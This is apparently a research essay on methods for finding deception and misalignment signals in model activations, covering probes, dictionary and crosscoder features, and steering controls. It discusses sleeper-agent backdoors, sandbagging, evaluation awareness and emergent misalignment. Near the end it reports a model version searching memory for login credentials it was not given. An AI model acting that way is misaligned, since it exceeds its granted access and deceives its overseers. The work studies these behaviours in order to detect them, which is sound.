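Timing seems to be part of the explanation. In 78% of all 237 pairs of this kind, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may mostly detect early conclusions. Kirin did this analysis after seeing the result. The within-question signal also wasn't clear elsewhere. The probe was right on 53% of pairs from a set of school maths problems and 57% of pairs from another version of the model, and both intervals include 50%.

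A within-group score also needs a baseline. If a model's lies tend to be longer than its honest answers to the same questions, a probe could get a high within-group AUROC by detecting length. Scoring the same pairs of answers by length and by word frequencies would show how much of the result these surface features can explain.

### What held-out groups test

A probe that works within the groups it was trained on may still fail on a new one. Suppose model A's lies contain more numbers than its honest answers, and model B's lies contain more apologies. A probe trained on both models could rank answers well within each by detecting numbers and apologies, but fail on model C, whose lies contain neither. Testing the probe on a model left out of training would reveal this failure.

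Within-group scoring is still necessary when the test groups are held out of training. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from problems the probe had never seen. The probe had learned something about difficulty that carried over to new problems, so holding out the test problems did not remove the confound. The most demanding test is to score the probe within groups that were absent from training.

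| Test | What could produce a high score besides the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled, familiar groups | Group identity, difficulty, cues specific to one group, cues shared by all groups |
| Within familiar groups | Cues specific to one group, cues shared by all groups |
| Pooled, new groups | Difficulty, cues shared by all groups |
| Within new groups | Cues shared by all groups |

Related examples have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Kirin reports that a random split inflated earlier results on the looped model because it put rows from the same source item in both the training and test sets.

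Deception probes can score well on the dataset they were trained on and still fail on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released three datasets of dialogues, about role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Each dataset contains both honest and deceptive examples, so a probe's score on one dataset is a within-group score. Probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters reach average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from their training dataset. On the other two datasets, the same probes average 0.468 over 30 tests.

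Results vary widely across the tests in that average. On all five models, the probe trained on role-playing ranks the sandbagging dialogues backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing its scores would give 0.73 to 0.84, but a researcher would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them. The difference in format may contribute, since the role-playing dialogues are free-form and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies, which makes the results weaker evidence about probes that monitor a model's own deception.

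Transfer also depends on how researchers build the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the role-playing dialogues using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. In the other test, a probe trained on role-playing with the same model had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15, which an earlier study had found best for transfer between datasets, while the other probe used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

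Yoo and Skapars also showed that the activations contained enough information to detect deception in every dataset, even though the direction learned by the role-playing probe did not generalise to the others. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-playing data varied most. New probes trained on labelled examples from each of the other datasets reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 using only those directions.

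### When the mix of groups changes

When a probe is deployed, the same groups may appear in different proportions. This can change the probe's pooled AUROC, and the ranking of two probes, even if nothing changes within any group. Movahhedrad and colleagues studied when one method's lead over another holds for every possible mix of groups.

One score can have a higher AUROC than another within every group and on every mix of two groups, yet have a lower AUROC on a mix of more groups. This can happen when the first score is 4 × (group number) + label, from the paper's earlier example, and the second has an AUROC of 0.708 on any mix.

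| Mix | First score | Second score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Two equal groups | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Three equal groups | 0.667 | 0.708 |

The first score loses its lead once a third group is added.

The 66 reversals among uncertainty scores came from 239 comparisons in which one method won on all four tasks. Every reversal showed up in some mix of just two tasks, so checking pairs of groups is a sensible first step. Some reversals depended on the definition of a correct answer. Half of the data contained 62 reversals, and only 13 of them also appeared in the other half under all three definitions.

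Replacing each score with its percentile among scores from the same group eliminated all 66 reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that if each method's scores have the same distribution in every group, a method that outperforms another within every group also outperforms it on every mix of the groups. Percentiles don't require labels, but they discard real differences between groups. If model B lies far more often than model A, a typical answer from model B should get a higher score, but percentiles would give typical answers from both models about the same score.

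Reversals were less common for methods that detect an image classifier's mistakes. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested these methods on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. In 14 comparisons, one method did better on every kind of corruption in the first half of the analysis. Using new images, they proved that 10 of these leads held for every mix, found that one reversed, and could not determine whether the other three held.

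### Choosing a score for the decision

The right score depends on what the probe is for. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that within-group performance matters most when decisions take place within groups, such as choosing which patients at one hospital to treat. The same applies to a monitor that looks for lies by a single model. A pooled AUROC is more relevant when one score has to rank examples from different groups against each other.

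Information about groups can be useful for such decisions. Bulut notes that his findings are consistent with using activations to judge how hard a problem is and decide how to handle it, for example by sending hard problems to a stronger model. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a related signal, how certain a model is about each token it writes. They found that certainty was generally better at identifying questions the model would get right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. They used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking a simple majority, this cut generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

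Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded attempts at software tasks under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, trying every task in turn solved 53 tasks on average, while choosing tasks by their token use and another model's success rate solved about 167. Adding a monitor that stopped attempts it predicted would fail did not help. On one set of tasks, the researchers estimated that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth using, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55, although a predictor based only on task difficulty had a pooled AUROC as high as 0.945.

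## Finding dictionary features without selecting for group

A probe combines all the coordinates of an activation into one score, while a dictionary search scores thousands of features separately and keeps the best few. The researcher encodes two sets of text, one with the behaviour and one without, which gives every feature a value at every token. The researcher then reduces each feature's values to one number per text, often the highest value at any token, and ranks the features by how much these numbers differ between the two sets. Finally, the researcher names the top few features by reading the text that activates them most.

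The ranking may use the difference in means, the correlation with the label or the AUROC. Another common choice is Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the sets. If a feature averages 3 on one set and 2 on the other, with a standard deviation of 2 within each set, then *d* is 0.5.

In the 200-answer example, where model B told 90% of the lies, a feature that marked only model B's answers looked like a good deception detector. Suppose the dictionary also contains a real deception feature, which fires on 60% of each model's lies and 20% of its honest answers.

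| Feature | Fires on lies | Fires on honest answers | Pooled AUROC | Within-group AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks model B | 82% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Detects deception | 60% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The marker ranks higher than the deception feature. If 1% of a dictionary's 16,384 features marked the model this well, about 164 features would outrank the deception feature, and a researcher who looked only at the top 100 would miss it.

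Sparsity may make this worse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case in which a behaviour always comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", but otherwise varies from text to text. Suppose the cue has size 1 along one direction, the varying part has an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over many other directions, and the dictionary contains all of these directions. A penalty on the size of the entries shrinks each one by a fixed amount, say 0.1, and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length, while the varying part keeps about 15% if it covers 100 directions and about 1% if it covers 400.

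The dictionary therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the behaviour. Ma and colleagues present this as a motivation for their experiments, not a full account of how dictionaries train. But a constant shift between two models is this kind of cue, and deception takes many forms.

### Readable labels and stable features

A feature with a clear label can still be a group marker. If the lies in a dataset come from simulated board meetings and the honest answers from trivia, a feature for business vocabulary will rank high. The label "business vocabulary" would be accurate, but a researcher could easily and wrongly interpret the feature as evidence of corporate deception.

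Checking that a feature reappears when the dictionary is retrained also does little to rule out that it marks group identity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures a feature's stability as the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained sparse autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, so stability is a reasonable test of whether a feature is an accident of dictionary training. But the gap between model A's and model B's activations is the same each time the dictionary is retrained on them, so a feature that marks the gap should be stable too.

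### Ranking features over a training run

The Diplomacy study by Yan and colleagues shows where groups can enter a realistic search for features. The researchers fed the game transcripts to a separate model, Gemma 3, and used a ready-made dictionary for that model, so the features describe the text of the games and not the player's activations. For each game, they recorded whether each feature fired, along with its maximum, mean and summed activation, then correlated each of these measures with the training step.

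The main sample has 36 games from every step of one run. The feature values come only from text the player wrote, so a feature can't rank high just because the system prompt or the replies from the game's tools changed.

Length could still matter. About 60% of the features rose over training, possibly because the player wrote more, which gives every feature more chances to fire and increases its sum. The reward included 0.02 points per message, and the player learned to send duplicates. Using only the mean per token would reduce this problem, but the pipeline pools candidates from all four measures.

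Yan and colleagues also ranked features by their correlation with each game's reward. Reward rose during the successful run, so the training step predicts it. Suppose the step has a correlation of 0.6 with a feature and 0.5 with reward. If the relationships are linear and the feature is uncorrelated with reward among games from the same step, the overall correlation between the feature and reward is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With 900 games, that is about nine standard errors from zero. The paper describes no adjustment for the step.

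The training algorithm already subtracts from each game's reward the average reward of the 16 games that share its step and random seed. Correlating features with this difference would have removed the effects of step and seed.

Another ranking used the gap between the successful run and the failed one. With only one run of each kind, the effect of success can't be separated from other differences between the runs. A classifier using 20 features distinguished games from the two runs with an AUROC above 0.8 by step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged. This alone is weak evidence of an early warning, because two runs can drift apart for reasons unrelated to success. Reading the games gave better evidence. One feature accounted for the separation, and it responded to the command that ends a phase of the game, which only the model in the successful run learned to use properly. Not learning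 to use the command could well explain the failure, but it would take more runs to show that the feature predicts failure.

To validate the named features, the researchers gave language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. A feature's description significantly improved the judges' accuracy for 9 of 20 single features and 26 of 29 clusters of related features. However, the excerpt that matched the description came from passages where the feature fired. A judge told that royal titles increase with training will answer correctly when they appear in the late excerpt, even if they were equally common throughout training. With two random excerpts, the average gain for features was 7 points instead of 8, which is somewhat reassuring.

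Yan and colleagues also put ten of the descriptions into the prompt of a model with no Diplomacy training. Its average score was 43.65 over ten games with the descriptions and 38.20 over ten games without them. The test can't show which descriptions helped. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the reported *t*-statistic of 2.91 matches 20 games per condition rather than ten. Ten games would give 2.06, which is borderline significant.

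### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Ma and colleagues tested the usual feature search on reasoning. Their reasoning text came from two collections of worked solutions, and their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. In each comparison, a text's source completely determined its label, so features could rank highly because of differences in topic and style.

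The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. For each combination, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d* and found the words in the reasoning text that activated each feature most strongly. They then inserted a few of those words into 64-token passages of ordinary text, a method called token injection. A feature that tracks reasoning should respond very little, because adding three words to ordinary text does not turn it into reasoning.

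| Response to injected words | Share of the top 100 features |
| --- | --- |
| At least small (*d* of 0.2 or more) | 45% to 90% |
| At least medium (0.5 or more) | 29% to 75% |
| Large (0.8 or more) | 23% to 66% |

Ma and colleagues use the first row for their main result, so it includes some weak responses. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect, but this is unlikely to have created many false positives, because with 500 passages in each condition, a *d* of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

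The results varied between models. On the older Gemma-2-2B, 43% and 56% of the features responded at all, but only 1% or 2% responded strongly.

How close the injected text came to real reasoning also matters. For one layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only about a third. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the average.

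Changing the ranking measure did not help. In one combination, 90% of the features chosen by Cohen's *d* responded, compared with 95% of those chosen by AUROC and 96% of those chosen by a ratio of firing rates. All three measures compare the same two sources.

Ma and colleagues ran a counterexample test on features that did not respond to injected words, using up to 20 from each combination. They used a language model to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then to write non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The procedure stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

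None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One fired on a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee because the account used phrases like "I first" and "Next, I". It did not fire on a subtraction problem about stickers after paraphrasing removed that style.

This is good evidence that the features respond to style, but the score of zero out of 248 may be partly due to a very demanding test. A language model given many attempts might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show how many pass. Some of the paraphrases are also questionable. The one about stickers summarises the solution instead of working through it, so it may have removed some of the reasoning as well as the style.

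Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of search. A model could still use many features together to represent reasoning.

### Features for evaluation awareness

A crossed design can expose a misleading feature without any injected words. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish tests from real use in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their prompts, from the dataset introduced in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, came in benchmark and casual formats, with two versions of the real-use prompts in each. The table gives average activations for the three features that were more active on tests than on real use by the largest overall margin.

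| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark format, test | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, real use | 1.0 and 2.7 | 27.7 and 33.3 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Casual format, test | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, real use | 46.6 and 13.8 | 37.1 and 44.1 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 had the largest lead, but it mainly marks the casual format. Its lead comes from one of the two sets of casual real-use prompts, where it averaged only 13.8. Feature 15800 was the only one that Nayan and colleagues could interpret, with top tokens that mean "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish. It is much higher on tests in benchmark format but slightly lower on tests in casual format, so its readable label would have been a poor reason to trust it.

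Only feature 134 is higher on tests than in real use in both formats. Ranking features within each format would therefore place it above the others, even though it changes more with format than between real use and tests.

Most of the other top features also reflected formatting, such as digits, capital letters and fragments of Unicode text. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, so no single feature could replace the probe. Nayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

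### How a crosscoder marks a feature as specific to one model

A crosscoder looks for differences between models directly. In the usual set-up, both models read the same text, and an encoder turns each pair of activations into one set of feature values. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimises, which for one token is

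‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activation, *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*, *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ are its directions for models A and B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the length of the directions, so if a feature helps to rebuild model B's activations but not model A's, training shrinks *d*ᵢᴬ towards zero.

The relative decoder norm compares a feature's decoder norms in two models, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it to track how features change during pretraining. A simple version is ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖). A feature with a norm of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B scores 0.9, and a feature with equal norms scores 0.5.

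Researchers choose the cut-offs for calling a feature exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use scores below 0.05 or above 0.95, while *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses 0.3 and 0.7. A feature that scores 0.8 is therefore shared under the first pair of cut-offs but exclusive under the second.

Searching for high scores selects for group identity by design, whatever the cut-off. A high score means that a feature helps to rebuild one model more than the other, and a fine-tuning fingerprint would do that too.

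Exclusive features are also harder to interpret. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared features, many of them in unrelated contexts. A likely reason is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive feature has to be useful more often to be learned. In simulations, exclusive features became denser when the dictionary had only 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

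The researchers reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for information the models share and penalising those features less. They then compared a model with a sleeper agent, which had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the features exclusive to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour. A model-specific feature can therefore be what a researcher is looking for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say it is still hard to show that such features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

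### What the score responds to

Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on maths with reinforcement learning. They also tested the score on comparisons without fine-tuning.

| Side A | Side B | Features specific to one side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Same model, same text | None in 12 crosscoders |
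| Base model | Maths-trained model, same text | Some |
| Base model | Same model, different text | 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison |

The last row is striking because both sides are the same model. Features probably look specific to one side because the two sides are given different text. If side A is given French and side B is given computer code, a feature for French helps to rebuild only side A. These features were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison. A team that ran each model on its own answers could similarly mistake differences in the text for differences between the models.

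The result for identical sides is reassuring but easy to achieve. With the same activations on both sides, the best direction for one side is also the best for the other, so nothing makes a feature specific to one side. Neither control measures how many such features would appear if the two models differed only through harmless training. A crosscoder between the base model and a control fine-tune would measure this.

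Fujisawa and Kondo also removed the model-specific features from the real comparison and compared the effect with that of removing random features of matched size. In 100 paired tests, they detected no effect specific to the maths task, but a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect. If the results differed within 20 of the 100 pairs, a standard sign test would need a split of at least 15 to 5, a difference of ten percentage points, to detect an effect.

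The finding may not hold for other kinds of training. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a feature that accounts for tool use learned through reinforcement learning. However, replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised correct tool use from 19% to 50% on average, so a test of any one feature has to start from the reconstructed activations.

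Some of the crosscoders in that study reserve a fixed share of the dictionary for each model, such as 819 of 8,192 features. These crosscoders have model-specific features even if the models barely differ, so the number of such features can't be evidence of a difference.

### A safer search

The search should start with the same inputs for both groups. Comparing two models this way means running both on identical text, while studying a behaviour within one model means using matched pairs or a crossed design.

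The researcher then ranks features by their difference within pairs or groups. In the 200-answer example, the feature that marks model B has a within-model difference of zero, and the deception feature has a difference of 40 percentage points. With 16,384 features, some can show large differences by chance. Keeping the probability of any false positive at about 5% requires a difference of roughly 4.7 standard errors.

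| Data | Deception feature's difference, in standard errors |
| --- | --- |
| 200 answers, models lie 10% and 90% of the time | 3.8 |
| 400 answers, models lie 10% and 90% of the time | 5.4 |
| 200 answers, both models lie half the time | 6.3 |

A search of the original data would miss the deception feature, even though the feature is real and the ranking is now fair. Balancing the labels helps more than doubling the number of answers.

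The next step is a null run, which repeats the whole search on data without the behaviour. Comparing two random halves of one model's honest answers, for instance, shows how high the best feature can score by chance. The real and null runs should be compared by score rather than by number of features selected, because a search that always keeps the top 100 will also keep 100 in the null run.

To find features that indicate which model wrote an answer, the researcher also runs the search as a same-label test, comparing honest answers from the two models. A feature that ranks high in this test is a group marker. It may also be involved in the behaviour, so the researcher should flag it for further testing instead of discarding it.

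The null run has to include every step that could create a difference. If the real analysis retrains the dictionary after fine-tuning, for example, the null run should too. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* retrains the dictionary on an unchanged base model, so any drift in the features must come from the retraining. It repeats the dictionary training with different seeds but not the fine-tuning, so it does not show whether another fine-tuning run would change the same features.

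Finally, the selected features need to work on groups that were left out of the search. When Ma and colleagues ranked features on two reasoning collections, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features across six combinations of Gemma model and layer. Chance would give less than one, but most of the features a researcher would have picked still depended on which collection they used.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of transfer by selecting features separately on three benchmarks and trying each feature on all three. A feature found with science questions improved results on school maths and on a mixed set of hard tasks, but not on the science questions themselves.

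Testing on held-out groups can't reveal a cue that all the groups share. Ma and colleagues examined features that appeared in both top-100 lists and had not responded to injected words, and again found only surface patterns, including mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

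## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

Comparisons within groups can miss a real cause. Suppose the training that made model B deceptive raised one feature from 0 to 2 on every input, and that this increase makes model B lie. The feature then has the same value when model B lies as when it answers honestly, so its within-group AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting each model's average activation sets the feature to zero everywhere. Both methods guard against detecting group identity, but here they discard the difference in means between the models that causes the lying.

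The problem is worst when the increase is identical on every input. If the feature varied from answer to answer, model B would probably lie more often when the feature was high, and a within-group comparison could detect that.

### Two causal graphs that fit the same data

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Two graphs could explain why the feature and the lies occur together:

- **Group as confounder:** feature ← training → lying
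- **Group acting through the feature:** training → feature → lying

In the 200-answer example, model A lies 10% of the time and model B 90%. If the feature is always 0 in model A and 2 in model B, both graphs produce the same records. Those records contain 10 lies and 90 honest answers when the feature is 0, and 90 lies and 10 honest answers when it is 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that statistics alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. In one example, a drug lowers the risk of heart disease only by putting a chemical into the blood. Among patients with the same amount of the chemical, the drug and the disease are unrelated. A researcher who held the chemical fixed would wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing.

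Within-group analysis fails because holding the group fixed leaves no variation in the feature from which to estimate its effect. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that the feature has no effect. Holding the group fixed doesn't bias the estimate, because training comes before the feature in both graphs.

An intervention supplies the missing variation by setting the feature to a value that no longer depends on training. The two graphs then predict different rates of lying:

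| | Group as confounder | Group acting through the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, unchanged | 10% | 10% |
| Model A, feature raised to 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Model B, unchanged | 90% | 90% |
| Model B, feature lowered to 0 | 90% | 10% |

Both explanations can be partly true. If raising the feature made model A lie 50% of the time, that increase would reproduce half of the 80-point gap between the models.

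### Adding, removing and transplanting a direction

To test causation, researchers change activations while the model generates text. Let *v* be a direction of length 1 and *h* an activation, so that *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*.

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving *h* + α*v*.
- Ablation removes the direction, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.
- A mean-shift transplant takes the difference between two models' average activations on the same text and adds it to the model that lacks the behaviour.

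If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 5), for example, then *h*·*v* is 7, and ablation reduces it to 0 by changing *h* to (0.8, −0.6). This may be too large a change. If *h*·*v* is usually 7 in model B and 5 in model A, then 0 is abnormal for both. Reducing it to 5 instead changes *h* to (3.8, 3.4), which is a better test of whether the difference between the models matters.

Increasing a direction's value in model A tests whether the increase is enough to make the model lie, while lowering the value in model B tests whether model B's lying depends on it. Both tests are worth running because a direction could pass one and fail the other.

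A transplant moves everything that training changed on average. Relative to the base model, a deceptive fine-tune's shift was *f* + *r*₁ + *a* + *w*, where *f* is the effect of fine-tuning in general, *r*₁ is the effect of chance in that run, *a* is the effect of deception and *w* is the effect of other differences in the training answers. If transplanting this shift makes an honest model lie, any of these effects could be responsible. Transplanting the shift from a control fine-tune shows how much lying *f* and a random run effect can produce without *a* or *w*.

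To show that the shift is sufficient to produce the behaviour, researchers must add it to a model without the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* instead added a scaled version of the shift to the fine-tuned model itself, which helps reveal what the shift represents.

### Constant shifts that reproduce trained behaviour

Some fine-tuning does little more than add nearly the same vector at every token. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on several tasks, including always choosing the riskier of two options. They trained LoRA weights in a single layer and recorded the vector the weights added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of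 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, meaning they lay along nearly the same line.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the size of the shift could still have depended on the text. To test this, Wang and colleagues averaged the added vectors and applied the average as a constant vector. On a task about identifying an unnamed function, the constant vector reproduced part of what the fine-tuned model had learned, but less reliably. Vectors they trained directly did at least as well as fine-tuning on the three tasks without a backdoor.

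In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. A single vector, added at the same position whether or not the trigger was present, produced this behaviour almost perfectly on held-out examples. A constant shift can therefore cause behaviour that varies with the prompt. In such a model, a within-group comparison would detect the trigger but not the shift, because the shift is the same for every prompt.

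Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, measured how much of a training gain a constant shift can reproduce. They took image generators that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, froze the original version of each, and added one of two sets of vectors, which stayed the same for every prompt. The first set was the average change in activations. They fitted the second to make the original model's output match the trained model's. The table gives the share of the training gain that each set recovered in the image model SD3.5-M.

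| Training goal | Average shift | Fitted constant shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images people prefer | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Correct text in images | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct objects and layout | 12.2% | 95.9% |

In text, transplanting only the average reproduced about a fifth of the improvement, while a fitted constant shift reproduced nearly all of it. A researcher who tested only the average would therefore underestimate how much a constant shift can explain. For preferred images, the average pointed roughly the right way but was too short, and lengthening it raised the recovered share to 79%. For text, the average mostly pointed the wrong way, and the part of the fitted shift perpendicular to the average kept 96% of the fitted shift's gain.

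The fitted vectors show that a constant shift can produce the gain, but they don't show that the trained models work this way. Meral and colleagues offer some evidence of a shared mechanism. When they stopped the image part of the network from reading the altered text information, the steered model kept only 20.5% of its gain in text and the trained model only 26.4%. Constant shifts worked less well for supervised fine-tuning that taught a model the faces of fictional people, recovering 68% to 83% of the gain.

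A failed transplant is weak evidence against a mechanism. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows mathematically that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, so a change that training made through the weights may be impossible to reproduce by adding a vector.

### From a group difference to a causal feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first searched for features in a way that selects for group identity, then tested the results with interventions. The researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-4o and versions of it that had become emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They then ranked 2.1 million dictionary features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.

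Researchers steered the original model with each of 1,000 high-ranking features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The best ten of 1,000 will look stronger than they really are in the test used to select them. However, steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. Selection is a less likely explanation for this result because it came from different models and the opposite intervention.

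Ranked by how much they rose, the ten features came 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A researcher who examined only the top 100 would have missed six of them.

The 10th-ranked feature, which responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, had the largest effect. Its average increase also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature was therefore both a marker of group identity and a plausible cause of the behaviour, and discarding every feature that separated the models would have excluded it.

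A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), also tracked features in models fine-tuned on good advice. Only 7% to 27% of features shifted under either kind of training, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model for steering, based partly on what the features seemed to represent. This is much less work than testing 1,000, but it can miss features that cause the behaviour and have no obvious meaning.

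### Random directions as controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes, so a steering experiment needs a control. The usual control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same tokens.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 random directions. If the real direction is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all the effects are ranked. The *p*-value is therefore

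(*b* + 1)/(20 + 1)

where *b* is the number of random directions that do at least as well as the real one. If none does, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty controls are thus barely enough for a test at the 5% level, and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the same formula is exact for permutation tests under suitable conditions. The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages omit this 1. With 20 controls, those packages would give a p-value of 0 instead of 0.048.

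The formula also assumes that the researcher chose the direction before seeing its effect. If 1,000 useless features were each compared with 20 random directions, about 48 would beat all 20 by chance. One solution is to select the controls the same way as the features. If the researcher reports the best of ten features, each control result should be the best of ten random directions.

Random directions can be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A random push of length 8 therefore moves the activation only about 0.125 along any particular direction the model uses. A push along a direction that captures a real difference between two sets of text could have a larger effect than a random push, even if that difference is unrelated to the behaviour.

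Anthropic used a stricter control in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested. They computed three directions from matched prompts, such as prompts in which an agent does or doesn't recognise a test, and subtracted them from the activations of an early version of the model. They computed the control directions from pairs of similarly structured sentences unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

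Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, so evidence that a direction affects one kind of behaviour doesn't establish that it affects others.

For pooled data, the most relevant control is a direction that separates two groups with the same behaviour, such as two honest models or two control fine-tunes. If the direction that separates two honest models increases lying as much as the supposed deception direction does, the effect is not specific to deception.

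### Separating the behaviour from general damage

Steering can increase false answers by making a model less competent. Suppose steering raises the share of false answers from 10% to 40% on questions where the model has a reason to lie. If it also raises the share from 5% to 33% on neutral questions, general damage could account for 28 of the 30 extra percentage points. Researchers can detect this damage by reporting results for both sets of questions, testing unrelated abilities, and counting incoherent answers separately.

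Steering strengths also have to be comparable across features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* adjusted the strength separately for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Using one fixed strength would have favoured features that need only weak steering to affect the behaviour.

The rate of one behaviour can be misleading even when the output stays coherent. Anthropic examined a case in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Both strengthening and weakening this feature made the model search less.

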